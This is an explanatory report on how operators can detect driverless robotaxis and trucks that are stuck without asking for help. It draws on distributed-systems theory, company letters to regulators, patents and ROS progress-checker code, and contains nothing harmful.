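# How to tell when a driverless vehicle is stuck and has not said so

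## What it means for a driverless vehicle to be stuck, and who can notice

A driverless vehicle is a car, van or truck that software drives, with nobody on board ready to take the wheel. Waymo, Tesla and Zoox run such vehicles as taxis in American cities, and Aurora runs driverless trucks. The software can handle most situations on the road. When it cannot handle one, it can send a request for advice to a person in an operations centre. Sometimes, though, a vehicle stops making progress and its software does not detect this, so no request goes out and another person or system has to notice the problem.

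*A Tesla Robotaxi Kept Driving In Circles, Stumped By A Parking Lot* (Dnistran, 2025) describes a ride that the passenger, Dan Burkland, filmed in Austin, Texas, in the summer of 2025. His robotaxi could not find its way out of a busy car park. It recognised the traffic cones closing the usual exit, but the temporary exit was the entrance, reached by a stretch of road marked only for traffic in the opposite direction. A human driver would have adapted, but the car kept circling. The safety monitor in the front passenger seat did not intervene, so after the sixth loop Burkland called support. The agent told him that the vehicle "seems to be failing to make progress". A lap later, a second agent joined the call and stopped the car. About a minute after that, it moved off at one or two miles an hour, and after about five or six minutes it was driving normally again with updated navigation guidance.

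A vehicle is stuck when it is making no useful progress towards its goal and is unlikely to resume without a change of plan or outside help. It can be stuck while moving, like the Austin car, which drove a long way without making useful progress. A robotaxi stopped at a red light is not stuck, because the light will change.

This definition is awkward to apply because it includes a forecast. A speedometer can show that a vehicle has not moved for three minutes, but not whether it will move in the fourth. The Austin car was arguably stuck from its first lap, since the plan it was following did not lead out of the car park. But one lap looks just like a driver hunting for the exit, so the evidence built up only as the laps repeated. The detection delay is the time from when a vehicle becomes stuck until a person or system outside its driving software detects this. In Austin that delay ended,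 at the latest, when Burkland picked up the phone. It does not include the time taken to respond, and the car did another lap before anybody stopped it.

### Four cases

In this report, a vehicle "knows" it is stuck if its software has detected the lack of progress and can act on it.

In the easiest case, which the industry designs for, the vehicle has detected that it is stuck and has asked for help. AVSC (2023), a best practice from the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, calls conditions that exceed what the driving system can handle "triggers", and a vehicle that meets one can request assistance. The weak point is then the answer, which may come late, as it did for many Waymo cars during a San Francisco blackout in December 2025, or not at all. When the US senator Edward Markey asked seven companies in February 2026 how they use remote staff, Interiano (2026), in *Aurora Responses to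 Request for Information*, replied for Aurora that a truck whose request goes unanswered would carry out a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway.

A vehicle may also detect that it is stuck but be unable to report it because its modem has failed or the mobile network is down. The companies' plans for a lost connection focus mainly on stopping safely. Waymo's letter to Markey describes cars that can keep driving until they find a suitable place to pull over, and Motional's letter describes a controlled stop. These measures protect people nearby, but they do not get the vehicle's report to the company.

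A vehicle can also be stuck without its software detecting the problem, so it sends no request for help. The Austin car seems to be an example, though the first agent may have been reading a warning off a screen, in which case some software had detected the problem and nobody had acted on it. Either way, a person got involved only after the passenger called.

In the last case, the vehicle is confidently doing the wrong thing. It gets steadily nearer to its software's target, but by a route that no sensible driver would take. This is not a way of being stuck, though people easily confuse it with one. Yoshida, in *Robotaxi's Million Dollar Question*, describes another Tesla that drove into an Austin construction zone in February 2026. On the way in, it was presumably making good progress according to its own plan, but a few metres later it was stuck. Again the passenger had to call, and the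 car took roughly four minutes to work its way out.

Philip Koopman, a researcher on the safety of automated vehicles, argues in AutoVision News' *AVSC Best Practice Defines Differences Between Remote Assistance & Remote Driving* that frequent calls for help may hurt a company's economics but are not a safety problem. The safety problem, he says, would be a vehicle that should have called for help and is instead "driving confused without realizing it". This description covers both the car that circles without realizing it and the car that drives briskly into a building site. The two cases should still be distinguished, because a measure of progress could in principle expose the circling car but would show no problem with the other.

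A vehicle is silently stuck if it is stuck and has neither reported it nor asked for help. This may be because the vehicle has lost its connection or because its software has not detected that it is stuck. An operator who looks only at incoming requests cannot tell these two cases apart.

### The vocabulary, and a gap in it

SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (J3016, 2021) supplies most of the terms. An automated driving system is the hardware and software that can perform the entire "dynamic driving task" on a sustained basis. That task includes the moment-to-moment work of steering, controlling speed, watching the surroundings and responding to them, planning manoeuvres, and signalling to others. It excludes what SAE calls strategic functions, such as choosing destinations and waypoints. The robotaxis described here are Level 4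 on SAE's 0-to-5 scale. A Level 4 system drives within defined limits, such as one city, and must be able to bring the vehicle to a safe stop without human help.

Under SAE's definitions, a Level 4 system monitors its own performance of the driving task, but the subtasks do not include making progress towards a destination. A stuck car could therefore circle a car park for an hour, keeping its lane, giving way and indicating correctly, and still be performing the task as SAE defines it. A manufacturer can measure progress too, but that is a separate measurement.

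The minimal risk condition is the "stable, stopped condition" that a vehicle should reach when it cannot or should not continue its trip. The Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022) describes it as where a vehicle stops and what it does while stopped. SAE allows for anything from a stop in the current travel path to a return to the depot, so a vehicle can be in a minimal risk condition while stuck and blocking a lane. It can also be stuck without coming near a minimal risk condition. According to SAE, a Level 4 system would need one if a failure kept it from driving reliably or if it left the operating conditions it was designed for. A car park with cones across the exit is not obviously either of these, and the Austin car kept moving.

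Remote assistance is advice or permission that a person gives to the driving system from a distance, while the system continues to do the driving. In SAE's example, a vehicle stops for an object that seems too large to drive over. A remote assistant looks through the cameras, sees an empty bag, and tells the system to proceed. SAE also includes "event-driven" in its definition, and BSI (2023), the British standards body, keeps the term in a version that extends the advice to passengers and other road users. It is clearer to separate the two ideas and use "event-driven assistance" only for remote assistance that a company gives solely when the vehicle asks for it. In Austin, help came from a distance, but a passenger had asked for it.

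In remote driving, by contrast, a distant person performs some or all of the driving task in real time. Six of the seven companies told Markey that their assistants do not do this. Tesla, the seventh, wrote that it allows remote driving as a last resort, at no more than 10 mph. Burkland suspected that somebody was steering his car remotely when it crept off at walking pace. Tesla's letter makes that plausible, but it dates from eight months later and does not discuss his ride.

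Operator monitoring means that people watch vehicles, or data from them, for signs of trouble, whether or not a vehicle has asked for help. Susanna Gallun, a lawyer at the University of Texas at Austin whom Yoshida interviewed, points out that J3016 (2021) defines no separate role of "remote monitor". Companies therefore use "monitor" as they choose. Zoox wrote in its letter that its remote staff monitor the fleet but are not "in the loop" until the driving system sends a request. Tesla wrote in its letter that its operators "monitor the help request queue" and do not connect to vehicles at will. SAE International notes that a person who notices a telephone ringing was not necessarily monitoring the telephone. Watching a queue of requests is similar to waiting for the phone to ring, so it is not operator monitoring in the sense used here. Waymo denies that its agents passively monitor vehicles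 at all, arguing that the driving system itself asks for help.

SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2026), a new edition dated 20 September, rewords the one-line descriptions of the levels. Level 4 is now described as automated driving under defined conditions "with human driving not needed to mitigate risk". SAE cautions that these descriptions are not the definitions of the levels. The definitions above come from the 2021 edition, which Waymo cited to Markey to distinguish remote assistance from remote driving.

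### An ordinary request for help

Most requests for help are routine. Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) gives the example of a car approaching a construction site where the cones are in an unusual pattern. The car's software cannot tell which lane the cones close, so it sends that question to the operations centre. While the car waits for an answer, its software stays in control and uses sensor data to keep driving or remain stopped.

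Software matches the car's request with a free agent whom Waymo has certified for that kind of question. The agent sees live pictures from the exterior cameras and a three-dimensional rendering of what the car perceives, and can rewind the feeds to see how the scene came about. The agent then answers the question, for example by saying that the cones close this lane. For harder scenes, the agent can ask the car to use a particular lane or propose a path. According to Waymo's letter, the average time from request to answer is seconds. The agent presumably accounts for most of that time, since the signal takes about 150 milliseconds one way from the American centres and 250 from those abroad.

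The car then checks the advice against the current state of the road and may follow it, wait or reject it. In one case Waymo describes, a car waited before taking a suggested route because a cyclist was about to enter it, then proceeded once the way was clear. Meanwhile, the agent has returned to a pool to await a request from another vehicle. Waymo says the driving system resolves the vast majority of its requests itself before an agent replies. If advice does not help and the car still cannot move, a roadside crew may have to retrieve it.

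Other companies use a different order. In Motional's *Smart Choices*, the robotaxi stops first and sends an agent the options it has worked out. The agent approves one or draws a different path, and the vehicle checks again that the way is clear before it moves. Motional's staff step in when a vehicle "stops and doesn't resume forward", which would not cover a car doing laps.

### The example fleet

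Some sense of scale is useful before going further, and Waymo has published enough to provide it. Waymo's letter, dated 17 February 2026, puts the fleet at over 3,000 vehicles and the number of remote assistants on duty worldwide at about 70 at any given time. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* reported the same two figures. Rounded to 3,000 and 70, they make a convenient example fleet:

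3,000 vehicles ÷ 70 assistants ≈ 43 vehicles per assistant

The figure of 43 comes from simple division. Waymo has not endorsed it and treats its operator-to-vehicle ratios as confidential. The 3,000 counts the whole fleet, including cars that are charging or parked at a depot. By Waymo's account, each assistant handles one request at a time rather than watching 43 cars, and nobody is assigned to a car that has sent no request, although Axios wrote of agents "overseeing" the robotaxis. None of the seven companies told Markey how often its assistants step in, so the frequency of requests is unknown.

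### Four ways of noticing

There are four deliberate ways to find a stuck vehicle, and the Austin car park can illustrate them all.

- Self-diagnosis leaves the job to the vehicle's own systems, which detect that it is stuck or in a situation it cannot handle. The car might have compared the distance it had driven with the distance still to go, found that the second figure was not shrinking, and sent a request.
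- Operator monitoring gives the job to people. Somebody looking at a map of the fleet might have seen one car tracing the same loop.
- An escalation timeout gives it to a clock. If a vehicle has made no progress within a set time, or if nobody has answered its request, the next step follows automatically: an alert to an operator, say, and later a call to a supervisor. Nothing has to understand why the car is still in the car park.
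- A spot check is a brief inspection of a vehicle chosen at random, with no alarm to prompt it. An operator would have looked at the Austin car only because its number came up.

In Austin, a passenger on his sixteenth robotaxi ride got tired of waiting and called support. As far as anyone outside Tesla can tell, his call, rather than any of the methods above, got the stuck car noticed. An empty car on its way to its next pickup has no passenger to make that call.

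## Why silence from a vehicle does not show that it is making progress

An operations centre that relies only on requests for help assumes that a vehicle is making progress if it has sent none. This is usually correct, but it can be wrong for four separate reasons, and fixing one does not fix the others. Computer scientists have already studied much of this problem, because a machine in a data centre also has to infer from messages, or their absence, whether another machine is still doing its job.

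### No wait is long enough to disprove "it will eventually move"

Suppose a robotaxi has been stopped behind a delivery van for 40 minutes, and someone at the company says the robotaxi will eventually move. The wait so far doesn't contradict this, and neither would a longer one, because the van could still leave in the next minute.

Computer scientists call a requirement that something good eventually happens a liveness property. Its counterpart is a safety property, a requirement that something bad never happens, whether or not the bad thing is dangerous. Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, gave liveness a formal definition. They treat a run of a program as an infinite sequence of states, and a partial run as a finite stretch from its beginning. A property P is then a liveness property if:

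for every partial run α, there is a continuation β such that α followed by β satisfies P

A car that has waited behind a van for 40 minutes could still drive on if the van leaves. Some such future is always possible, so no record of the car's past, however long, can disprove the claim that it will eventually move.

The Verge (2021) reported a similar case from Chandler, Arizona. A driverless Waymo minivan got stuck at an intersection, and the company sent a roadside crew to extract it. When the crew arrived, the minivan started to drive away, then pulled over and completely blocked a three-lane road. It had eventually moved, but this did little to help the passenger.

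A violation of a safety property, by contrast, always shows up in a finite portion of the run, as Lamport explains in *Session 9 Liveness*. Adding a time limit turns the requirement that the vehicle eventually move into a safety property, "it moves within T seconds." If T seconds pass without movement, no later event can undo the failure, so software can check this property while the vehicle runs.

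*Detecting that an autonomous vehicle is in a stuck condition* (Herbach and Fairfield, 2015), a patent for Google, where Waymo began, describes a check of roughly this kind. The vehicle first determines that its speed is at or below a threshold, set between zero and three metres per second, and that it has detected no traffic signal or stop sign. It then identifies a cause, such as a pedestrian, another vehicle or an object, and starts a timer whose length depends on that cause. If the same cause is still holding the vehicle up when the timer runs out, the vehicle signals that it is stuck. The patent does not establish that any car on the road uses this design.

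A car that exceeds the time limit of T seconds has failed to move for that long, but it may be waiting properly for a long goods train. A car can also get nowhere without ever exceeding the limit. Mike Johns, a Waymo passenger, said his car circled eight times while he was trying to reach the airport (Fortune, 2025). A timer that starts only when a car slows down does not start while the car moves steadily. Choosing T is also hard, since a short limit produces false alarms and a long one leaves vehicles stranded.

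Alpern and Schneider also proved that every property is the combination of a safety property and a liveness property. For example, "the car reaches the airport without hitting anybody" combines the safety property "it never hits anybody" with the liveness property "it eventually reaches the airport". A car that never moves satisfies the safety property. Checks on collisions, lane-keeping and red lights also test only safety properties, so a stuck car can pass all of them.

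People can still know when a car is stuck. The definition allows any continuation, however improbable, and assumes an endless run, but a robotaxi has a finite battery, and 40 minutes behind a van is very good evidence that it is stuck. This is not proof, so any alarm has to rest on a chosen limit or a judgement of probability.

### From a distance, a slow system and a dead one look alike

Suppose the last message an operations centre has from a car was sent 90 seconds ago, as the car approached a tunnel. The car's computer may have crashed, or the mobile network may be delaying the next message. If there is no limit on how long a message can take, the centre cannot tell which.

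The best-known result in this area concerns computers that must agree on something, such as whether to record a transaction in a database. In the proof, each computer, or "process", starts with a 0 or a 1, and the processes must settle on one value by exchanging messages. Every message arrives, but it may take any length of time. The processes may run at any speed and have no synchronised clocks, so they cannot use timeouts. *Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process* (Fischer, Lynch and Paterson, 1985) proves that no method can guarantee agreement under these conditions if one process may stop without warning.

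The first of the proof's two steps shows that in some starting position both outcomes are still possible. Suppose instead that every start allowed only one outcome. One could then take a start that must end in 0 and change the processes' values one at a time until it became a start that must end in 1. Somewhere along the way, two neighbouring starts would have opposite outcomes but differ in only one process's value. If that process stopped before doing anything, the others would have the same information in both cases and reach the same decision, which is a contradiction.

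The other step shows that, whichever message is due next, there is an order of events in which it arrives and both outcomes are still possible. An unlucky series of delays can therefore keep the group undecided for ever, even though every message arrives.

This theorem shows that agreement between processes cannot be guaranteed when one of them may die and the others cannot tell a dead process from a slow one. People sometimes cite it as proof that nobody can tell the two apart, but Fischer and his colleagues assumed this when they ruled out clocks, timeouts and any other means of detecting a death. An operations centre has clocks, and somebody there can look through a car's cameras without first reaching agreement with the car. Fischer and his colleagues also wrote that their result does not show such problems to be unsolvable in practice, and they called for more realistic assumptions about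 timing.

Chandra and Toueg, in *Unreliable Failure Detectors for Reliable Distributed Systems*, took up the problem in 1996 by allowing for mistakes. Their failure detector is a module that keeps a list of processes it suspects of having crashed, and can add names to the list or remove them. They judge it by two kinds of property:

- Completeness concerns crashes that the detector misses. In the strong version, every process that crashes eventually comes under permanent suspicion by every process still working.
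- Accuracy concerns false suspicions. In the strong version, no process comes under suspicion before it has crashed.

A detector must be both complete and accurate to be useful. It could catch every stuck vehicle by suspecting all vehicles, or avoid every false alarm by suspecting none. An operations centre that looks only at vehicles that have asked for help is close to suspecting none. It wastes no time on healthy vehicles that send no request, but it never finds a stuck vehicle that stays silent.

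Timeouts can supply both properties to the extent that timing is predictable. Chandra and Toueg describe a scheme in which each process regularly sends an "I am alive" message, which engineers call a heartbeat. If a heartbeat is late, the receiver suspects the sender. If it then arrives, the receiver withdraws the suspicion and allows that sender more time in future. If delays have an upper limit, even an unknown one, the false suspicions eventually stop. If the limits are known and the clocks are perfectly synchronised, timeouts give a perfect detector. Waymo reports 150 to 250 milliseconds for a one-way signal, so on an ordinary day its network is probably much closer to the predictable case than to the one in the theorem. A tunnel or an overloaded mobile mast can make delays less predictable for a while.

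A guarantee that a failure will be detected eventually is still of little help to the people behind a blocked junction. Chen, Toueg and Aguilera (2000), in *On the Quality of Service of Failure Detectors*, point out that a detector that takes an hour to notice a crash is useless to an application that needs many decisions a minute. They propose measuring how long detection takes, how often the detector makes a mistake and how long each mistake lasts. All three are needed. In one of their examples, two detectors are both right 75% of the time about a process that is working normally. The first alternates between 12 units of trust and 4 of suspicion, and the second between 3 and 1, so the second raises four times as many false alarms. If each alarm interrupts one of 70 remote assistants, the number of false alarms matters more than the percentage of time the detector is right.

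Chen and colleagues also show that detection time can have a firm upper limit even when the network is erratic. The sender transmits heartbeats at fixed intervals, and the receiver checks for each one at a fixed delay after its scheduled departure. With a heartbeat every 10 seconds and a delay of 5 seconds, the receiver detects a crash within 15 seconds regardless of network conditions. This version needs synchronised clocks, which GPS can provide. A shorter delay causes more false suspicions when messages are late.

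An operations centre can therefore learn quickly that a vehicle's computer has stopped. But this work on failure detectors covers only crashes, in which a process halts for good. A stuck vehicle's computer has usually not crashed. The Austin robotaxi could have sent its heartbeats on time throughout its laps, and even a perfect crash detector would not have flagged it.

### The same fault can cause the problem and hide it

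Cloud engineers know this problem well. *Gray Failure* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2017) draws on incidents in Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, to describe components that are failing but look healthy to the software monitoring them. In its simplest example, the part of a system that handles requests is stuck, but the part that sends heartbeats still works. The monitoring software therefore reports the system as healthy, while the customer waiting for an answer considers it broken. *Gray Failure* (Huang and Li, 2024) illustrates how easily this can happen with a single process that runs 233 threads, or strands of work, at once and can appear alive while something inside it is seriously wrong.

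Huang and colleagues define a gray failure as a case in which at least one user of a system observes that it is unhealthy while the system's own observer finds it healthy. For a robotaxi, the users are the passenger and, more loosely, the traffic behind. The observer is whatever software on the car or at the company checks that all is well. This gives four combinations:

| | Passenger and traffic notice no problem | Passenger or traffic notices a problem |
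|---|---|---|
| **Monitoring software finds no problem** | Normal driving, or a fault with no effect yet | Gray failure: nobody sends help |
| **Monitoring software finds a problem** | Early warning, or a false alarm | Known failure: help can follow |

One of the Azure incidents closely resembles the Austin ride. Some virtual machines (simulated computers that customers rent) had lost most of their network connection, for example because of a software bug. The manager monitoring them did not detect the problem, because their heartbeats reached it by an internal route that did not use the broken connection. Recovery began only after a customer reported the problem. In Austin, too, help came after the passenger called.

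The definition does not cover every silently stuck vehicle, because it requires a user who notices the problem. An empty robotaxi that stops on a deserted street at three in the morning may have no such user. Such a failure can be harder to detect than one in a cloud server, because the server's customers complain.

A single error in a driving system can affect both the part that drives and the part that checks on the driving. If a planner's interpretation of the scene is wrong, its estimate of its own progress may also be wrong, because it bases that estimate on the same interpretation. This is the opposite of the weakness in the Azure example, where the monitor and the fault were on separate paths.

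*Determining the stationary state of detected vehicles*, a Waymo patent by Silver and Ferguson (2022), describes software that sorts the stationary vehicles around a car into short-term and long-term stops. Suppose a robotaxi pulls up behind a row of parked cars and its software mistakes them for a queue at a traffic light. The robotaxi waits, which would be correct in a queue. If its check for being stuck relies on the same classification, the check treats a long wait as normal and raises no alarm. The robotaxi could sit there until the owner of the last parked car comes back, even though its sensors and computer are working.

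The check in Herbach and Fairfield's patent could miss a stuck vehicle in a similar way. Its timer starts only if the vehicle has detected no traffic signal. Read literally, this means a car that mistakes some other red light for a traffic signal would wait for it to turn green without ever starting the timer.

How much the driving software and the check have in common depends on the design. *Managing Maneuvers for Autonomous Vehicles in Certain Situations* (2023), a patent application, describes a vehicle whose planning system determines whether the vehicle is stuck, and only then brings in a separate system to plan a manoeuvre. If the planning system fails to detect that the vehicle is stuck, the separate system is not brought in, however good it may be at getting the vehicle out of trouble.

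A shared fault can also undermine recovery. In another incident that Huang and colleagues describe, a storage server was running out of capacity, but a reporting bug hid this from the manager that distributed the data. The manager kept sending data to the server, which crashed, restarted and received more data, because restarting did not fix the bug. The system eventually took the server out of service, which reduced total storage and put more pressure on the remaining servers, and the failures spread. Similarly, if a car replans its route from the same mistaken map of a car park, the map is still wrong.

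Some invented numbers show how much a shared fault can matter. Suppose a check misses 5% of stuck situations when the software has read the scene correctly. Suppose also that half of all stuck vehicles got stuck through a misreading that blinds the check completely. The overall miss rate is then:

(0.5 × 100%) + (0.5 × 5%) = 52.5%

A company that tested the check only on scenes its software understood would measure 5% and be wrong by a factor of ten.

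The shared-fault argument does not always hold. The car behind the parked cars has misread them, but its wheel sensors and clock still correctly record that it has not moved for ten minutes. A check that used only those two would not share the planner's mistake, although it would also flag a car waiting in a genuine queue. Software that recognises unfamiliar scenes might catch the misreading, but that is different from noticing a lack of progress. The Azure evidence also does not show how often vehicles fail in this way. Huang and colleagues report from experience that gray failure is behind most cloud incidents, and nobody has published a comparable finding for robotaxis. Their recommendations still apply to vehicles, however: track several signs of health rather than a heartbeat alone, approximate what users experience, and combine observations from many components somewhere outside the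 core system.

### Ordinary halts look the same

Even a company with perfect data on the position and speed of every vehicle would have to interpret it, because a speed of zero is normal at a red light, in a queue, at a pedestrian crossing or while a passenger looks for a seat belt.

The numbers make this harder than it sounds. Waymo puts its fleet's weekly mileage at over four million. Spread over the 3,000 vehicles and all 168 hours of the week, that comes to:

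4,000,000 miles ÷ 3,000 vehicles ÷ 168 hours ≈ 8 miles per vehicle per hour

If the cars average 25 mph while moving, which is a guess, each moves about a third of the time, so about 2,000 of the 3,000 are stationary at a typical moment. Most of those will be parked, charging or waiting for a customer, and the company can exclude the ones at its depots by location. But if three of the 2,000 are stuck, a stationary car picked at random has only about a 1 in 700 chance of being one of them.

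The length of a stop helps to show whether a vehicle is stuck or waiting. Red lights rarely last more than a couple of minutes, so a vehicle that has not moved for ten minutes is probably not waiting at one. But a queue outside a stadium can last longer than that, and a vehicle at the back of the queue sends the same data as a vehicle that has mistakenly lined up behind parked cars. Movement is no more conclusive, since a car circling a block may be stuck in a loop or looking for somewhere to pick up its passenger.

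During the San Francisco power cut of 20 December 2025, it was particularly hard to tell whether a stopped car was stuck. According to Bloomberg's *Waymo to Update Software Across Fleet After Major Power Failure* (2025), Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns, but occasionally ask a person to confirm the safest choice first. A car standing at a dark junction might therefore have been waiting its turn, waiting for an answer or stuck without having reported it, and a police officer on the pavement could not have told which. Waymo could identify the cars that had sent a request, but it could not use the queue of requests to tell cars waiting their turn from any that were silently stuck.

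The usual test of waiting a little longer would not have worked well that evening either. *Autonomous vehicle driving in South of Market*, the San Francisco County Transportation Authority's account of a March 2026 hearing, records Waymo's explanation that a surge of requests had delayed its responses. Because responses were late, a long halt was no longer a sign of anything unusual.

### How many vehicles are silently stuck

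The example fleet allows a rough estimate of the size of the problem. Let s be the share of vehicles stuck at a given moment and u the share of stuck vehicles that have not reported it. Then:

silently stuck vehicles = 3,000 × s × u

If 1 vehicle in 1,000 is stuck and 5% of stuck vehicles fail to report, this gives 3,000 × 0.001 × 0.05 = 0.15 vehicles. If 1 in 100 is stuck and half of them fail to report, it gives 3,000 × 0.01 × 0.5 = 15. Mixing the assumptions fills in the middle:

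| Share stuck | Share of those not reporting | Stuck vehicles | Silently stuck vehicles | Chance that a silent vehicle is stuck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 5% | 3 | 0.15 | about 1 in 20,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 50% | 3 | 1.5 | about 1 in 2,000 |
| 1 in 100 | 5% | 30 | 1.5 | about 1 in 2,000 |
| 1 in 100 | 50% | 30 | 15 | about 1 in 200 |

All the rates are illustrative, since no company has published either kind. The hundredfold gap between the top and bottom rows reflects how little outsiders know. The calculation also assumes all 3,000 vehicles are on the road, so the result is too high if many are at a depot.

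It also assumes that every vehicle that reports being stuck really is. But Waymo says its cars resolve most of their requests for help unaided, so most of those cars were presumably not stuck. Allowing for false reports would not change the figures of 0.15 and 15, because they count only stuck vehicles that have not reported. It would slightly raise the chances in the last column, because fewer healthy vehicles would be silent. False reports would also take up the assistants' time.

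The last column shows that silence is some evidence that a vehicle is not stuck. In the top row, the absence of a report cuts the chance that a vehicle is stuck from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 20,000. In the bottom row, it only halves the chance, from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 200. The strength of this evidence depends almost entirely on u, the share of stuck vehicles that fail to report, and an operator who sees only incoming requests cannot measure u. Vehicles that never report do not appear in the queue, so a low count of requests could mean that few vehicles are stuck or that few of the stuck ones report it.

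An average of 0.15 vehicles amounts to 3.6 hours a day of vehicles standing or circling without anybody at the company knowing, and an average of 15 amounts to 360 hours. At the lower average, if vehicles get stuck independently of one another, there is about a 14% chance at any moment that at least one is in that state. Independence is a poor assumption on a bad day, when one cause can stop many vehicles together. SFCTA counts at least 63 instances in which people had to retrieve Waymo cars manually because of the power cut. That is about twice the 30 stuck vehicles in the bottom row, although the retrievals did not all happen at the same moment and many of those cars may have asked for help.

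Each of these averages is the number of vehicles silently stuck at a typical moment, which equals the number of new cases per hour multiplied by the average length of a case in hours. An average of 0.15 could come from about 22 cases a day lasting ten minutes each, or from fewer than four lasting an hour. Cutting the average case from an hour to ten minutes would reduce the 15 vehicles in the bottom row to 2.5, even if vehicles got stuck just as often and reported it no more reliably.

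## The case for self-diagnosis: measuring progress on board

A vehicle that detects that it is not making progress can ask for help within seconds, whether or not anyone is watching it. The companies that run driverless vehicles rely mainly on this method, for good reasons.

The vehicle has the most information about its own situation. Its software receives everything the sensors record, many times a second. It also holds the vehicle's plan, which a dot on a fleet map does not show. For example, it may have recorded that the car stopped for a delivery van and ruled out driving round it because a cyclist was coming. An operations centre receives only part of this information, and with a delay.

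Self-diagnosis also makes better use of people. If the 70 assistants in the example fleet had to watch every vehicle, each would follow about 43 and would mostly see cars driving normally. An assistant who only answers questions can help whichever car has one. In its letter to Senator Markey, Waymo contrasts its agents with aircraft dispatchers, who monitor a flight throughout. Waymo also says that a car asks for help in ambiguous situations "even if the ADS [automated driving system] can confidently proceed". A car designed this way should ask too often rather than too rarely, which is the better error if the concern is vehicles that get stuck without reporting it.

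Supporters can also point to improvement over time. Waymo wrote that its cars now make materially fewer requests per mile. Motional wrote that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and now account for about 6%, because its cars have become better at changing lanes and avoiding things. Motional's figures are shares, so the total may not have fallen. Fewer requests could also mean that the cars had become worse at noticing trouble.

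### Who starts an exchange

The seven companies' letters broadly agree that the vehicle should start the exchange, with some differences in detail:

| Company | Who starts an exchange with remote staff |
|---|---|
| Waymo | The driving system |
| Aurora | The truck, by sending a "trigger" |
| Motional | The vehicle, which recognises the situation, stops and asks |
| Nuro | Staff support a vehicle when it "encounters uncertainty or unusual situations" |
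| Tesla | The driving system or a rider |
| Zoox | The driving system, although staff also monitor the fleet |
| May Mobility | Unclear: the letter mentions sessions that its team "initiates" |

May Mobility may just have worded this loosely. The same letter describes agents who suggest driving choices or approve those the vehicle proposes, and approving a proposal at least sounds like responding to the vehicle. Only Tesla's letter says riders can start an exchange, and the Austin ride shows why that matters.

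None of the letters reports how often a vehicle needed help and failed to ask. Waymo's letter comes closest to outside evidence. In 2025 TÜV SÜD, a certification company, audited Waymo's remote assistance programme and spent several days at one of its centres. The auditors examined training, daily practice, and whether the agents' work counted as assistance rather than remote driving. As Waymo describes the audit, they did not look for cars that should have called for help but didn't.

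### Checking that the vehicle has moved

The letters do not explain how the software decides that a vehicle is stuck, but robotics offers open examples. ROS, the Robot Operating System, is a free collection of software that many laboratories and robot makers use. Its current generation, ROS 2, has a navigation package called Nav2, and Nav2's *simple_progress_checker.cpp* contains a complete progress checker in about a hundred lines. It works as follows:

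1. Store the robot's position as a baseline and note the time.
2. At every check, measure the straight-line distance from the baseline to the robot's present position.
3. If that distance is more than 0.5 metres, count this as progress, make the present position the new baseline and restart the clock.
4. If more than 10 seconds pass without such progress, report a failure.

Users can change both numbers. With the defaults, a robot passes if it averages slightly more than 5 centimetres a second in any direction. ROS's *Class SimpleProgressChecker* describes the checker as making sure that the robot is "actually progressing towards a goal". But the code compares the robot's position only with an earlier position, not with the goal, so a robot driving steadily away from its destination passes.

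A variant, Nav2's *PoseProgressChecker*, also counts a turn of 0.5 radians, about 29 degrees, as progress. This avoids false alarms when a robot has to turn in place to face a doorway, but it also lets a robot that keeps spinning pass the check indefinitely.

Suppose the circling car drove 300-metre laps at 3 metres a second, which are invented but plausible figures for a car park. Each lap would take 100 seconds, and the car would cover half a metre in a sixth of a second. The baseline would keep moving with the car, so the default checker would never raise an alarm.

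The defaults suit small robots, and larger numbers would work better here. If the lap is at most 100 metres across, the car can't get more than 100 metres from its baseline, so a rule that it must get 150 metres away within five minutes would catch it. That rule would also flag a car in a slow queue for a car ferry, and it would miss a car circling a large city block.

Other checks look for oscillation, in which a robot switches repeatedly between two options. ROS's *move_base*, the documentation for an older navigation program, describes a timer that restarts whenever the robot has moved a set distance. In ROS's *move_base.cpp*, the default distance is 0.5 metres and the default time limit is zero, which turns the check off until somebody sets a limit. ROS's *teb_local_planner::FailureDetector* averages the robot's forward speed and turning speed over a recent period. If a robot rocks backwards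 and forwards, its movements cancel out and both averages are close to zero. ROS's *OscillationCritic* acts earlier, by discouraging moves that would send the robot back and forth. None of these is likely to catch the circling car, which keeps driving forwards and mostly turns the same way.

### Counting the planner's failures

When a robot's planning software cannot find a way forward, that is a more direct sign of trouble than a lack of movement. By default, ROS's older navigation program allows 5 seconds without a route, or 15 seconds without a valid speed and steering command, before it tries a recovery manoeuvre such as clearing old obstacles from its map. A related program, described in Nature Robots' *MBF Parameters*, waits 5 seconds for a valid command and by default does not limit the number of attempts.

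This method can detect a blocked path before the vehicle has stood still for long, but only if the planner reports a failure. In ROS Answers' *stuck robot problem* (2018), a user described a robot that seemed stuck while its software kept sending it a speed of zero. Zero is a valid speed, so he suspected that the program detected no failure and never started its recovery manoeuvre. That was one user's diagnosis on a forum, but the weakness is easy to see in the code's logic. The Austin car's planner presumably also produced a valid path on every lap.

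### Measuring progress along the route

The obvious remedy is to measure what the passenger cares about, the distance still to go. Let r be the distance remaining along the planned route, and let b be the smallest value of r so far on this trip. The software then applies this rule:

raise an alarm if b has not fallen by at least m metres in the last T minutes

Measuring progress against b lets the check catch the circling car. Suppose the car has 3,000 metres to go when it enters the car park, gets to within 2,900 metres at the closed exit, then drives back round to 3,050. A check that compared r with its value a minute earlier would find progress during part of every lap. But b would stay at 2,900, and with T at five minutes the alarm would sound five minutes after the car first reached the closed exit.

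Nav2 already contains part of this idea but uses it for a different purpose. Its *AdaptiveToleranceGoalChecker* counts consecutive control cycles in which the robot gets no closer to its goal. After 15 such cycles, it can treat a robot near its goal as having arrived, which is a sensible compromise when the robot cannot quite reach its charging dock. The same lack of progress in a car still 2,900 metres from its destination would be a reason to call for help.

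Route changes make the check difficult to design. If the police close a bridge, a car may have 6,000 metres to go instead of 3,000. It could then drive well for several minutes without beating its old best, and the check would raise a false alarm. An engineer might reset b whenever the car plans a new route to prevent this. But a car that plans a new route on every lap would then reset b every 100 seconds and never reach the five-minute limit.

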